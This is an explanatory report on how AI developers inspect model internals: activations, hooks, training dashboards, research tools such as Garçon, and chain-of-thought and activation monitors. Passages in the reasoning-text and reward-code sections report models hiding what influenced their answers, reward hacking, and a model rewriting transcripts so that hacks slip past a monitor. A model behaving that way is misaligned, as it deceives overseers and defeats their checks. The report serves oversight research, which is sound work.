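# When AI Developers Build Tools to Inspect Their Models' Internal State, and Why They Delay

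## What a model's internal state is and which tools read it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage, performs a long series of calculations, and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The numbers it computes between input and output make up its internal state. Users do not see these numbers, and the computer overwrites most of them almost at once. A developer who wants to examine them needs code that copies them while the model runs, or that runs the model again on the same text.

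Developers have reason to inspect a model's internal state. They design the training process, but training produces the model's abilities, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. Internal measurements can also show that a training run or a released model has gone wrong, sometimes before anyone could tell from the model's text. For both purposes, it matters when developers build the tools, because they can recreate only some of the records years later.

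### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of this processing in equations. The example here follows the last token, "is", in the passage "The capital of France is".

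The model holds a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the row for "is" as that token's embedding, $x^0$. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the transformer carries from layer to layer for each token. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

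Each layer then adds to the list twice. An attention block computes a weighted mixture of information from the residual streams of this token and the tokens before it, which is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". A feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on that position alone. For layer $l$:

$$x^{mid} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X^{l-1})$$

$$n^l = g(x^{mid} W_{in}^l)$$

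$$x^l = x^{mid} + n^l W_{out}^l$$

Here $X^{l-1}$ stands for the residual streams of all the tokens so far, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are matrices whose values come from training, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Its results, $n^l$, are the neuron activations. (Transformers also rescale the numbers before each block, a step that these equations leave out.)

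After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by another matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities: $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_s e^{z_s}$. If training went well, "Paris" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the passage, and runs it through the layers.

An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing an input. The matrices are the model's weights, which change at every step of training and then stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training.

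Leaving the rescaling aside, the final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block. A researcher who has copied those outputs can therefore split the score for "Paris" into each block's contribution.

Researchers copy activations using hooks, which are pieces of code attached at named points in a model to read or change the activations there. Anthropic's engineers call the hooks in their research tool Garçon "probes" (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *Garcon*, 2021). *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that can read four kinds of point: the residual stream, the output of an attention block, the output of a feed-forward block, and the rescaled residual stream just before the final scores. The user also has to name a layer and a token position, such as layer 16 at the last token of the prompt.

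A developer can easily read the wrong values from a model. In vLLM, a leading inference server (software that runs a trained model efficiently for many requests at once), Llama-family models wait until the next layer begins to add a layer's feed-forward output to the residual stream. A simple hook at the end of the layer copies only the feed-forward output, and a developer who mistakes this for the residual stream gets no error message. Khatri's library does the addition before it passes the result on.

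The other practical difficulty is that a large model produces so many activations that someone has to choose which to keep. Elhage and colleagues say that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 layers and that a feed-forward block typically has four neurons for each number in the residual stream. If the stream were 10,000 numbers wide, such a model would produce about 4.8 million activations per token, counting only the neurons and the residual stream after each layer.

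### Four kinds of tool

Training dashboards plot telemetry, the measurements a system records about itself while it runs. OpenAI (2025), announcing its purchase of the dashboard maker Neptune, mentioned tools that compare thousands of runs, analyse metrics across layers and reveal problems. Research tools such as Garçon and the newer *vLLM-Lens* let a researcher attach hooks to a trained model, run chosen text through it, and read or alter the activations. Activation stores hold activations copied in bulk, each with a record of the token it came from. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that a single layer's activations over 3 billion tokens take up about 33 terabytes. Detectors that run while the model is in use are small classifiers that score activations for one kind of behaviour, such as help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For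 Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed such detectors in user-facing versions of Gemini.

In ordinary software, engineers would call all of these white-box. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, uses that term for monitoring based on a system's internals, and "black-box" for tests of the behaviour a user would see. For AI models, a monitor is an automated check that reads telemetry, activations or text and raises an alert. Engineers use dashboards and detectors to answer questions they thought of in advance, such as how fast the error is falling or whether a request looks like an attack. Research tools and stores let them ask new questions, which is important when something unexpected happens.

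### Reasoning text is output

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or harmful interactions. The monitor's job is similar to that of a detector on activations, and developers may run both. But the monitor reads text the model has already produced, so it needs no hook.

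The structure of a transformer gives us reason to expect the words to be informative. While the model processes a passage, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model outputs a token and takes it in again as input. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks some of the working must appear there, by default in a form people can follow. They also note that when a task does not need written reasoning, the text can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in the activations.

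*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested how open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) respond to misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The study suggests that detecting such cases may require monitoring the models' activations, though a hint that leaves no trace in the text may not leave one in the activations that a detector would recognise. Reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning did acknowledge the influence.

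*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes the distinction. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z_T$ the written reasoning and $Z_L$ the internal computations that also contribute to the output. A chain-of-thought monitor observes $(X, Z_T)$, while an activation monitor observes $(X, Z_T, Z_L)$. A perfect activation monitor can never be less accurate than a chain-of-thought monitor, because it could always ignore $Z_L$. But real detectors are far from perfect, and most read only a few points in the model, so the theorem does not show which monitor a developer should prefer. Korbak and colleagues note that the activations at one layer do not represent the whole reasoning process.

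### When the tool arrives, and what is left for it to read

A developer can build an inspection tool before a training run starts, while a finished model is in routine use, or after an incident. Building it before the run lets the developer collect telemetry from the first step and choose which checkpoints to keep. Once a model is in use, the developer has to add inspection to a system built without it. Goodfire, for example, had to modify an existing inference server, SGLang, before it could collect activations quickly. After an incident, engineers write the tool to explain what happened, and they work with whatever records survive.

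The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for software measurement, calls an application properly instrumented when developers can troubleshoot an issue without adding more instrumentation. Few AI systems could meet that standard for every possible question, and deferring some of the work is a normal form of technical debt (a shortcut that saves work now but makes later work harder). How much harder depends on which records the developer can recreate.

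Activations follow from the weights and the input tokens, so anyone who has kept both can recover them later by running the text through the model again. Goodfire chose to run finished text through Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), because a model can process the tokens of a finished text together but has to generate new ones one at a time.

The copies are close but seldom exact. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three models on identical text while varying the number format and the batch size (how many texts the computer processes together). With bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format, changing only the batch size typically moved a vector of activations by about 1% of its length because of rounding error. Across all the settings, only 0.076% of the individual verdicts on prompts changed for small detectors trained on these activations.

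Text that the model has to generate again is much less stable. Rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token then depends on different preceding text. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size caused 25% of the examples to diverge by the twentieth generated token. None diverged with the more precise 32-bit format. So a developer who stores only the prompts may get a different answer, with different activations, when running them again. Storing the generated tokens too removes the problem, because the developer can then feed the whole exchange back in as input.

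The software in Khatri's experiment did not log the generated tokens, but it stored the logits at certain positions. Because the models always chose the highest-scoring token, Khatri could work out the missing tokens at those positions from the logits. The software stored nothing between the fifth and tenth generated tokens, or between the tenth and twentieth. If two runs differed at the sixth token and agreed again by the tenth, no later analysis of those files could show it.

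For some records there is no second attempt at all:

- Telemetry that nobody recorded. A developer can recompute the model's prediction error at a given step if the checkpoint and the data from that step survive. The processing time of one machine on one night, or the set of requests that happened to share a batch, leaves nothing to recompute from.
- Checkpoints that the developer deleted. Training again on the same data yields a different model. Khatri cites work in which low-level numerical differences alone made training runs vary about as much as a new random seed did. An old checkpoint can also have a practical use, as Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier one if a model's reasoning text becomes harder to monitor during training.
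- Inputs that the developer discarded. Without the text there is nothing to run through the model.

Discarded inputs are a particular problem for detectors on live traffic, which can work well and still keep little record of what they read. The library in Khatri's *Undercurrent* logs its detectors' verdicts but records only the shape and number format of the activations. One of its two logging channels strips out prompt text by default. When a detector that runs alongside generation falls behind, the library by default drops the oldest waiting activations to avoid slowing the user's response. These choices are sensible for a busy service with private data, but an engineer who later doubts a verdict may have no way to check it unless the operator kept the conversation somewhere else.

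### Research and incident detection

Interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network produces its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Sharkey and colleagues give a stricter test for the mechanistic branch of the field: researchers understand a network's decision-making when they know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The goals they list include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting when a model will acquire a particular ability.

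Incident detection means recognising that a training run or a released model has a fault, or is doing something its developer does not want. The time to detect is the interval between the start of a fault and the moment the developer recognises it. The official vocabulary comes from computer security and is narrower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US standards agency NIST, calls any observable occurrence an event, and reserves "incident" for one that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. A model that gives worse answers after a software update does not meet that definition, yet its developer would want to know. The guidance also says that an adverse event often needs further analysis before anyone can tell whether it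 is an incident. The same is true in AI development, where someone has to find out what an event such as a jump on a dashboard means.

Most interpretability research can wait for tools, because a researcher with the stored weights and text can study a 2024 model in 2026, although nobody has the findings in the meantime. Research on how abilities emerge during training also needs checkpoints saved during the run. In incident detection, however, the fault continues while the tool is missing. Google notes that white-box monitoring can reveal problems that are about to occur and failures that automatic retries conceal, whereas black-box tests show only what is already going wrong. An internal monitor can therefore shorten detection time when a fault appears inside the system before it affects users, provided that the monitor was running when the fault began.

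## Dashboards and logs that watch a training run

Training telemetry is one of the easiest internal records to keep, because the training software computes most of the numbers anyway. A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token in it, measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For OPT-175B, which Meta trained in late 2021 to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance, a batch held 2 million tokens. The dashboard plots a few numbers from each step.

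### What the dashboard records

The main curve is the loss, the model's average prediction error. For a batch of $N$ tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the correct tokens a probability of about 14%, taking the geometric average. The loss normally falls quickly at first and then slowly. Engineers look for spikes, which are sudden jumps, and for divergence, when the loss climbs and does not come back down. A bug that merely makes the model learn more slowly is much harder to see, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the loss of a new model ought to be.

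The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Its norm, $\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, measures how sensitive the loss on a batch is to the weights as a whole. Training software usually clips the gradient, shrinking it when its norm exceeds a limit. The norm can also help developers choose data before the main run. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta's paper on the model of that name, reports that Meta left out parts of a public text collection, some of them because they made spikes in the gradient norm more likely in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

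Activation norms are computed with the same formula, from the residual stream at a given layer. If the norms keep growing, the activations approach the largest value the number format can hold. Meta stored OPT's weights in a 16-bit format with a narrow range, in which very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divided the gradients by the same factor. Software of this kind lowers the factor whenever the gradients overflow, so a factor that falls towards zero indicates repeated overflow.

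The largest attention logit takes more explaining. An attention block contains several heads, each of which decides separately how much every token should draw on the tokens before it. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for each token $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$, and scores the pair by multiplying them together. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, defines the signal for head $h$ as the highest score anywhere in the batch:

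$$S^h_{max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \max_{i,j} \; q^h_i \cdot k^h_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the scores into shares of attention, so a head with one score far above the rest gives nearly all its attention to a single token.

Tracking this signal used to look computationally demanding. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, saves memory by never storing the full table of scores, and recalculating the table would add a pass whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. *Motif 3* (2026) avoids the extra pass by using the running maximum that FlashAttention already keeps for each row of the table. It reduces these maxima to one number per head and checks that number every 10 steps. This adds negligible computation, but it required changes to low-level attention code.

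Dashboards also show hardware readings. While training SmolLM3, a small open model, Hugging Face logged GPU temperatures, memory use and compute utilisation, with automatic alerts for anomalies. But Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) calls throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, the most important infrastructure metric.

| Signal | Faults it can reveal | Faults that can leave it normal |
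|---|---|---|
| Loss | Spikes, divergence, badly shuffled data | A bug that slows learning from the first step |
| Gradient norm | Batches or numerical errors that would move the weights too far | One unstable attention head, until its effect is large |
| Activation norm per layer | Numbers growing towards the limit of their format | Mistakes in the data or in the reward |
| Largest attention logit per head | A few heads growing out of control | Faults outside attention |
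| Throughput and hardware readings | Failing machines, slow storage, software bottlenecks | Any fault in what the model learns |

Developers also track signals specific to particular model designs. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of one such model, LongCat-Flash, monitor the similarity between the router's weights for different experts. The same paper cites work by Qiu and Yao on biased rounding errors in FlashAttention that corrupt the weight updates, a problem that a dashboard plotting only the largest logit is not designed to show.

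### OPT-175B: telemetry with people in the loop

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and led staff to replace more than 100 host machines. At each manual restart, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of machines replaced and the number of manual restarts.

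The loss also diverged several times. Staff could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. But a checkpoint saved shortly before the divergence might already contain the problem, so they used internal signals to choose one. They had noticed that divergence tended to coincide with a spike in the activation norm of the final layer and a collapse of the loss-scaling factor. They therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norms drifted down.

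Much of the rest was trial and error. Early in the run the team cut the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), saw progress stall, and switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor by hand recovered the run from some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software reduced the pressure on activation norms and ran faster. Meta published the team's logbook with the model, and the paper refers readers to it for the exact settings.

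The OPT team had useful telemetry from inside the model, but it showed a divergence at roughly the time it happened, and people then had to decide what to do. The correlation that Zhang and colleagues report also doesn't establish the cause. Large activations may have driven the loss up, or something else may have caused both.

Developers have since automated much of the hardware work. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at an Argonne National Laboratory training programme, Foreman (2026) set aside about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it running. The outline included checkpointing and automatic restarts.

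### Kimi K2: a signal that became a control

Moonshot wanted to train Kimi K2 with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns more from each token than the usual choice, AdamW. It first tried Muon on a smaller model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active for each token. The largest attention logits soon passed 1,000. According to Moonshot, logits that high usually make training unstable, with large loss spikes and occasional divergence.

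The usual remedies did not suit Kimi K2. One common method caps the logits after the attention head computes them, but the underlying query-key products can keep growing. Another rescales the queries and keys, which Moonshot could not do because Kimi K2's compressed attention never builds the full keys during inference.

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, uses the logged number directly. After each step the software compares every head's largest logit with a threshold $\tau$. If the logit is higher, it computes

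$$\gamma_h = \frac{\tau}{S^h_{max}}$$

and, in ordinary attention, multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma_h}$ each. Suppose that $\tau$ is 100 and a head reaches 400. Then $\gamma_h$ is 0.25, the software halves both sets of weights, and the same input would now give a score of 100. (Kimi K2's heads share some of their key weights, so Moonshot used a variant that leaves the shared part alone.) Only a few heads grew out of control in practice, which is why Moonshot clips them one at a time.

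In the full run, the largest logits climbed quickly to the cap of 100 and settled below it only after about 30% of the training steps. *Kimi K2* reports no loss spike in 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot did not train the full model a second time without clipping, so nobody knows how many spikes clipping prevented. But a logged signal did expose the problem in a smaller test, before it could affect the loss of the full run, and the fix then ran automatically.

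A dashboard that shows one average per layer could hide an imbalance among the layer's attention heads. *NCP-ArchPreview*, a 2026 model also trained with Muon, used a safeguard that normalized queries and keys across a whole layer, but its attention logits still grew. According to the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), a few heads came to dominate, and spikes in the overall gradient norm eventually followed. The safeguard had controlled only the combined scale of the heads. Normalizing each head separately suppressed the growth.

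A threshold that works in one run can also be wrong for another. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a finished model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose largest logit was already about 4,800. Between 26 and 28 of its heads had logits above 100. These heads were attention sinks, which usually direct most of their attention to one token, and further training changed the largest logit by at most 1%. An alarm set at 100 would have gone off continually even though nothing was wrong. Here, the change from the starting value is more informative than the value itself.

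### Faults that leave the loss curve normal

Public accounts of training tend to cover the problems that developers solved. Hugging Face makes this complaint about technical reports, and its own account of SmolLM3 is unusually candid about what went wrong. Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs for nearly a month.

Within hours of the launch, throughput plunged. Engineers saw in the machine logs that the drop coincided with slow disk reads, and traced it to a shared storage system that was evicting parts of the training data. They moved the data to local disks, but sharp drops continued, with nothing unusual in the hardware readings. The engineers then found that they could reproduce the drops on any single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault. The cause was the data loader, the software that feeds text to the model, which built an index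 that grew with the number of training steps. After they replaced it, the loss became noisier because the new loader read long documents in order, so one poor file of code could fill a batch. They fixed this by shuffling the sequences.

Unlike these faults, the next one did not change any curve on the dashboard. For two days after the relaunch, the loss fell and the logs showed nothing suspicious. But at around 1 trillion tokens, tests of saved checkpoints showed that the model was improving too slowly and was doing worse than SmolLM2, its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, had done at the same stage.

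SmolLM3 was too large for one GPU, so the software split its weight matrices between two, a method called tensor parallelism. Both GPUs used the same random seed to set their starting weights, so the two parts were correlated when they should have been independent. The engineers confirmed the diagnosis by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split. They fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run from the beginning.

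Hugging Face credits the discovery to the evaluations, and in particular to the checkpoints it had kept from SmolLM2. Without those checkpoints, the team would have seen only that the model was steadily improving. Comparing the starting weights on the two GPUs would probably have exposed the bug before the first step, but nobody thought to do this because smaller experiments using the same split had given sensible results.

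*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August 2026 account of a similar problem in training Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One dataset contained examples of bad behaviour followed by the model's admission of it, and the training was supposed to teach only the admission. A bug gave all the model's turns full weight, so the model learned the bad behaviour too. The loss is a poor way to detect this kind of error because it measures how well the model predicts its training text, including text it should not imitate. Behavioural tests did show the damage. When Anthropic started a response with harmful content, the model continued in the same way about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before it had introduced the dataset.

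### What a late discovery costs

For a bug present from the first step, the compute lost is everything spent before someone notices. Take a run the size of Kimi K2's, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

$$C = 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}$$

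If a developer has 4,096 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, and each sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the whole run takes about 2.07 million GPU-hours, or 21 days. The GPU count, price and speed are illustrative and do not come from Moonshot.

| Fault caught after | GPU-hours lost | Time lost on the cluster | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the run | 20,700 | 5 hours | $41,000 |
| 10% of the run | 207,000 | 2.1 days | $413,000 |

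Catching the fault 1% of the way through the run instead of 10% saves about 186,000 GPU-hours. Extra logging that slowed the run by 0.1% would use about 2,070. On average, the logging would therefore save more GPU-hours than it used if there were more than roughly a 1% chance that the run contained a fault it would reveal that much sooner. This leaves out the engineers' time to build the tool, which could easily cost more than the extra GPU time on the first run, though later runs would share that cost.

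SmolLM3 was close to the 10% case. Hugging Face expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second, which fits the length of the run only if the figure is per GPU. At that speed, the trillion tokens of training it abandoned took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the planned run. The loss is usually smaller if a fault begins partway through, because the developer can return to the last good checkpoint. This works only if a good checkpoint still exists and someone can identify it, as Meta's staff had to do with OPT.

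### Reward code that could read the reasoning

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, reward code scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward code may be a simple program or another model acting as a grader. Many developers try to keep the reward code from reading the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons. If the reward depends on that text, a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the text becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

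Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error had also affected two models from the previous generation, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's description of the error omits when it began and which check exposed it.

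It was not the only such error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to a separate one that exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, then gave new estimates for the share of training episodes with exposed reasoning:

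| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic added that it had previously believed almost all the sources of leakage were gone, only to discover more.

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examines OpenAI's own account, graders could read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

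A dashboard would have been unlikely to show that graders could see the model's reasoning. OpenAI compared graders that could and could not see it and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave, so a plot of average reward would have looked ordinary. Redwood accepts most of OpenAI's case that the harm was small, but argues that a rare effect can matter even if it is not visible in an average. Suppose a model mentioned a misaligned goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. Average reward would barely move, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal.

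The effect on Anthropic's models is also uncertain. In April the company said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It reported a small change on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Other things had also changed between the models, so this result alone cannot show that the exposure caused the increase. By August, in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

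Anthropic had automated monitors reading its training episodes. It tested a key component of them on realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The component flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview rewrote the transcripts over several rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning, around 40% of the hacks it tried to disguise fell below that threshold. But these monitors look for bad behaviour by the model, whereas the exposure was a fault in the code around it. The way to find that fault is to check the reward code's inputs.

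Redwood Research suggests doing this by hand, and estimates that someone who read 100 random inputs, knowing what to look for, would probably have found the 8% error. If a fraction $f$ of episodes is affected, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is $1-(1-f)^n$. For an 8% error and 100 samples, the chance is more than 99.9%, which supports the estimate. It falls to about 18% at the 0.2% rate later estimated for Opus 4.6, and to below 1% for the error that affected less than 0.01% of samples. Finding an error that rare with 95% probability would take a sample of about 30,000.

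To catch rare errors, Redwood proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. It guesses that noticing the error during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood labels its reconstruction of events inside Anthropic as speculation, and these estimates deserve the same caution. Even if they are several times too low, the work would have been small compared with the training runs.

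## Research tools for opening a trained model

A research tool, unlike a dashboard, has to give access to any part of the model on demand, because a researcher studying a finished model usually chooses each question after seeing the answer to the last. Anthropic built such a tool, Garçon, in 2021, the year the company was founded, and Elhage and colleagues described it that December.

### Garçon, step by step

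The researcher launches a Garçon server with one command, giving it a name and the location of a saved model. Garçon determines the model's configuration and how many GPUs it needs. The researcher then connects from a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code with its results, and sends some text. By default, the server returns the logits for every token.

To look inside, the researcher attaches a hook to a named point in the model, such as "layers.4.mlp.post_activation" for the neuron activations in layer 4. The hook can copy the activations into a storage area on the server, or replace them with altered ones for the rest of the calculation. After the run, the researcher makes a separate request to collect whatever the hook saved.

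Suppose a researcher wants to know whether neuron 123 in layer 4 helps the model continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They first run the passage unchanged and note the logit for "Paris", then attach a hook that sets the neuron to zero and run the passage again. If the logit falls, the neuron was contributing, at least on this passage. Researchers call this ablation. Elhage and colleagues sometimes set the neuron to its average value instead, since zero may be an unusual value for it. The researcher can write each new hook in the notebook and send it to the running server without reloading the model.

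### When a model spans several machines

For a small model, none of this requires a server. PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write neural networks, has built-in hooks, and the notebook, model and hook can all share one program's memory.

Large models don't fit on one machine. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which takes about a terabyte of GPU memory in a 16-bit format. Holding it requires at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and a typical machine has eight. Each GPU then has its own process, which holds only some of the layers or a slice of each one. A hook in the notebook's process cannot reach a layer on another machine. If tensor parallelism has split a feed-forward block, no single process has all of the block's neuron activations. The processes also need one another's results, so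 a notebook that ran only its own part would stall waiting for the others.

Garçon runs one process per GPU, and one of these processes listens for requests. It passes each request to the others, they all carry it out in sync, and Garçon gathers the results if they are on different machines. A researcher can write the same hook whether the model runs on one GPU or several machines.

The amount of data is a separate problem. The earlier GPT-3-sized example produces about 4.8 million activations per token. At two bytes per activation, a 1,000-token passage would produce 9.6 gigabytes, whereas the residual stream after a single layer would take only 20 megabytes. Garçon therefore saves only what a hook specifies.

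It also lets the hook do calculations on the server, so a researcher who wants only the norm of a vector gets back one number instead of 10,000. This matters most when Anthropic's researchers search large collections of text, sometimes millions of examples, for the tokens that activate each neuron most strongly. For a layer of 40,000 neurons, the activations for 100 million tokens would fill 8 terabytes. A hook that keeps a running top ten for each neuron holds 400,000 entries, however long the search runs. Elhage and colleagues say that sending back the full activations would make such searches orders of magnitude slower.

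The design makes simple experiments awkward, because the researcher has to attach a hook, run the model and then fetch the result. Anthropic wrote a simpler wrapper for the common case of examining one passage.

### What Garçon cost and what it changed

Garçon took about 1,000 lines of code to write. Elhage and colleagues report that Anthropic came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work, and that other teams used it to explore models informally. It was useful even for models small enough to run in a notebook, because loading a mid-sized model onto a GPU is slow. A server that already holds the model shortens what they call the "time to first plot" of a new experiment.

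They give no timings, but tests in *NNsight and NDIF* suggest how much this could matter. On a machine with four GPUs, loading Llama 3.1 8B (a model with 8 billion parameters) took about 6 seconds, while a standard experiment that swaps activations between inputs took about a third of a second. Loading took about 18 times as long as the experiment, and loading time grew almost in proportion to model size.

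The 1,000 lines cover only the top layer of the system, which runs on infrastructure Anthropic already had: shared storage for saved models, code that splits a model among GPUs and moves data between them, and the GPUs themselves. A company that trains large models needs most of this anyway, so it could add a tool like Garçon with little extra work. A university group would have to build or borrow the infrastructure. *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among Anthropic researchers, makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, which people can often interpret), saying that the mathematics is relatively simple and the hard part of scaling up is the distributed infrastructure.

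The work continued after 2021. In spring 2026 an Anthropic job advertisement still listed building Garçon as a representative project. Later that year the company advertised for an early member of a new infrastructure effort within its interpretability team. The new hire would make access to frontier models secure, private and easy for every researcher.

Elhage and colleagues describe Garçon's implementation as closely tied to Anthropic's model code and infrastructure, which also made the tool hard to share. They published the design and invited other labs to get in touch, but those labs would have had to write their own versions.

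Another obstacle to running Garçon as a public service was that its users send arbitrary Python code to the server. Colleagues can reasonably work this way, but it is dangerous to let strangers do so. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that each user therefore needs a separate copy of the model, while Elhage and colleagues say that several users may share a server. Both accounts can be right if users share a server only when they trust each other, because Garçon stores each user's results separately but does not restrict what their code can do.

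### Tools from OpenAI

OpenAI released an interpretability tool before Anthropic existed. The tool, Microscope, which InfoQ (2020) covered that April, is a collection of ready-made pictures of what each neuron in a vision model responds to. It includes eight or nine models (OpenAI gives both numbers), all of which interpretability researchers already studied often. Making the pictures systematically can take hundreds of GPU-hours, so making them once for everyone saved a lot of work. It also cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds. But users could not run new inputs through a model or change its activations.

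Microscope did not cover OpenAI's language models, which were the company's largest. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that researchers later used Microscope to study CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI announced in 2021, and found neurons that responded to an abstract concept such as a particular person.

OpenAI released *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024) in March 2024. The tool helps users find out why a language model chose one token over another, or why an attention head attended to a particular token. It identifies the neurons, heads and sparse autoencoder features that contributed, and lets users intervene on them without writing code. According to InfoQ (2024), the release included software with hooks for running GPT-2 models. The developers built the tool for small language models and demonstrated it on GPT-2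 small, the smallest version of a 2019 model, although GPT-4 was a year old by the time of the release.

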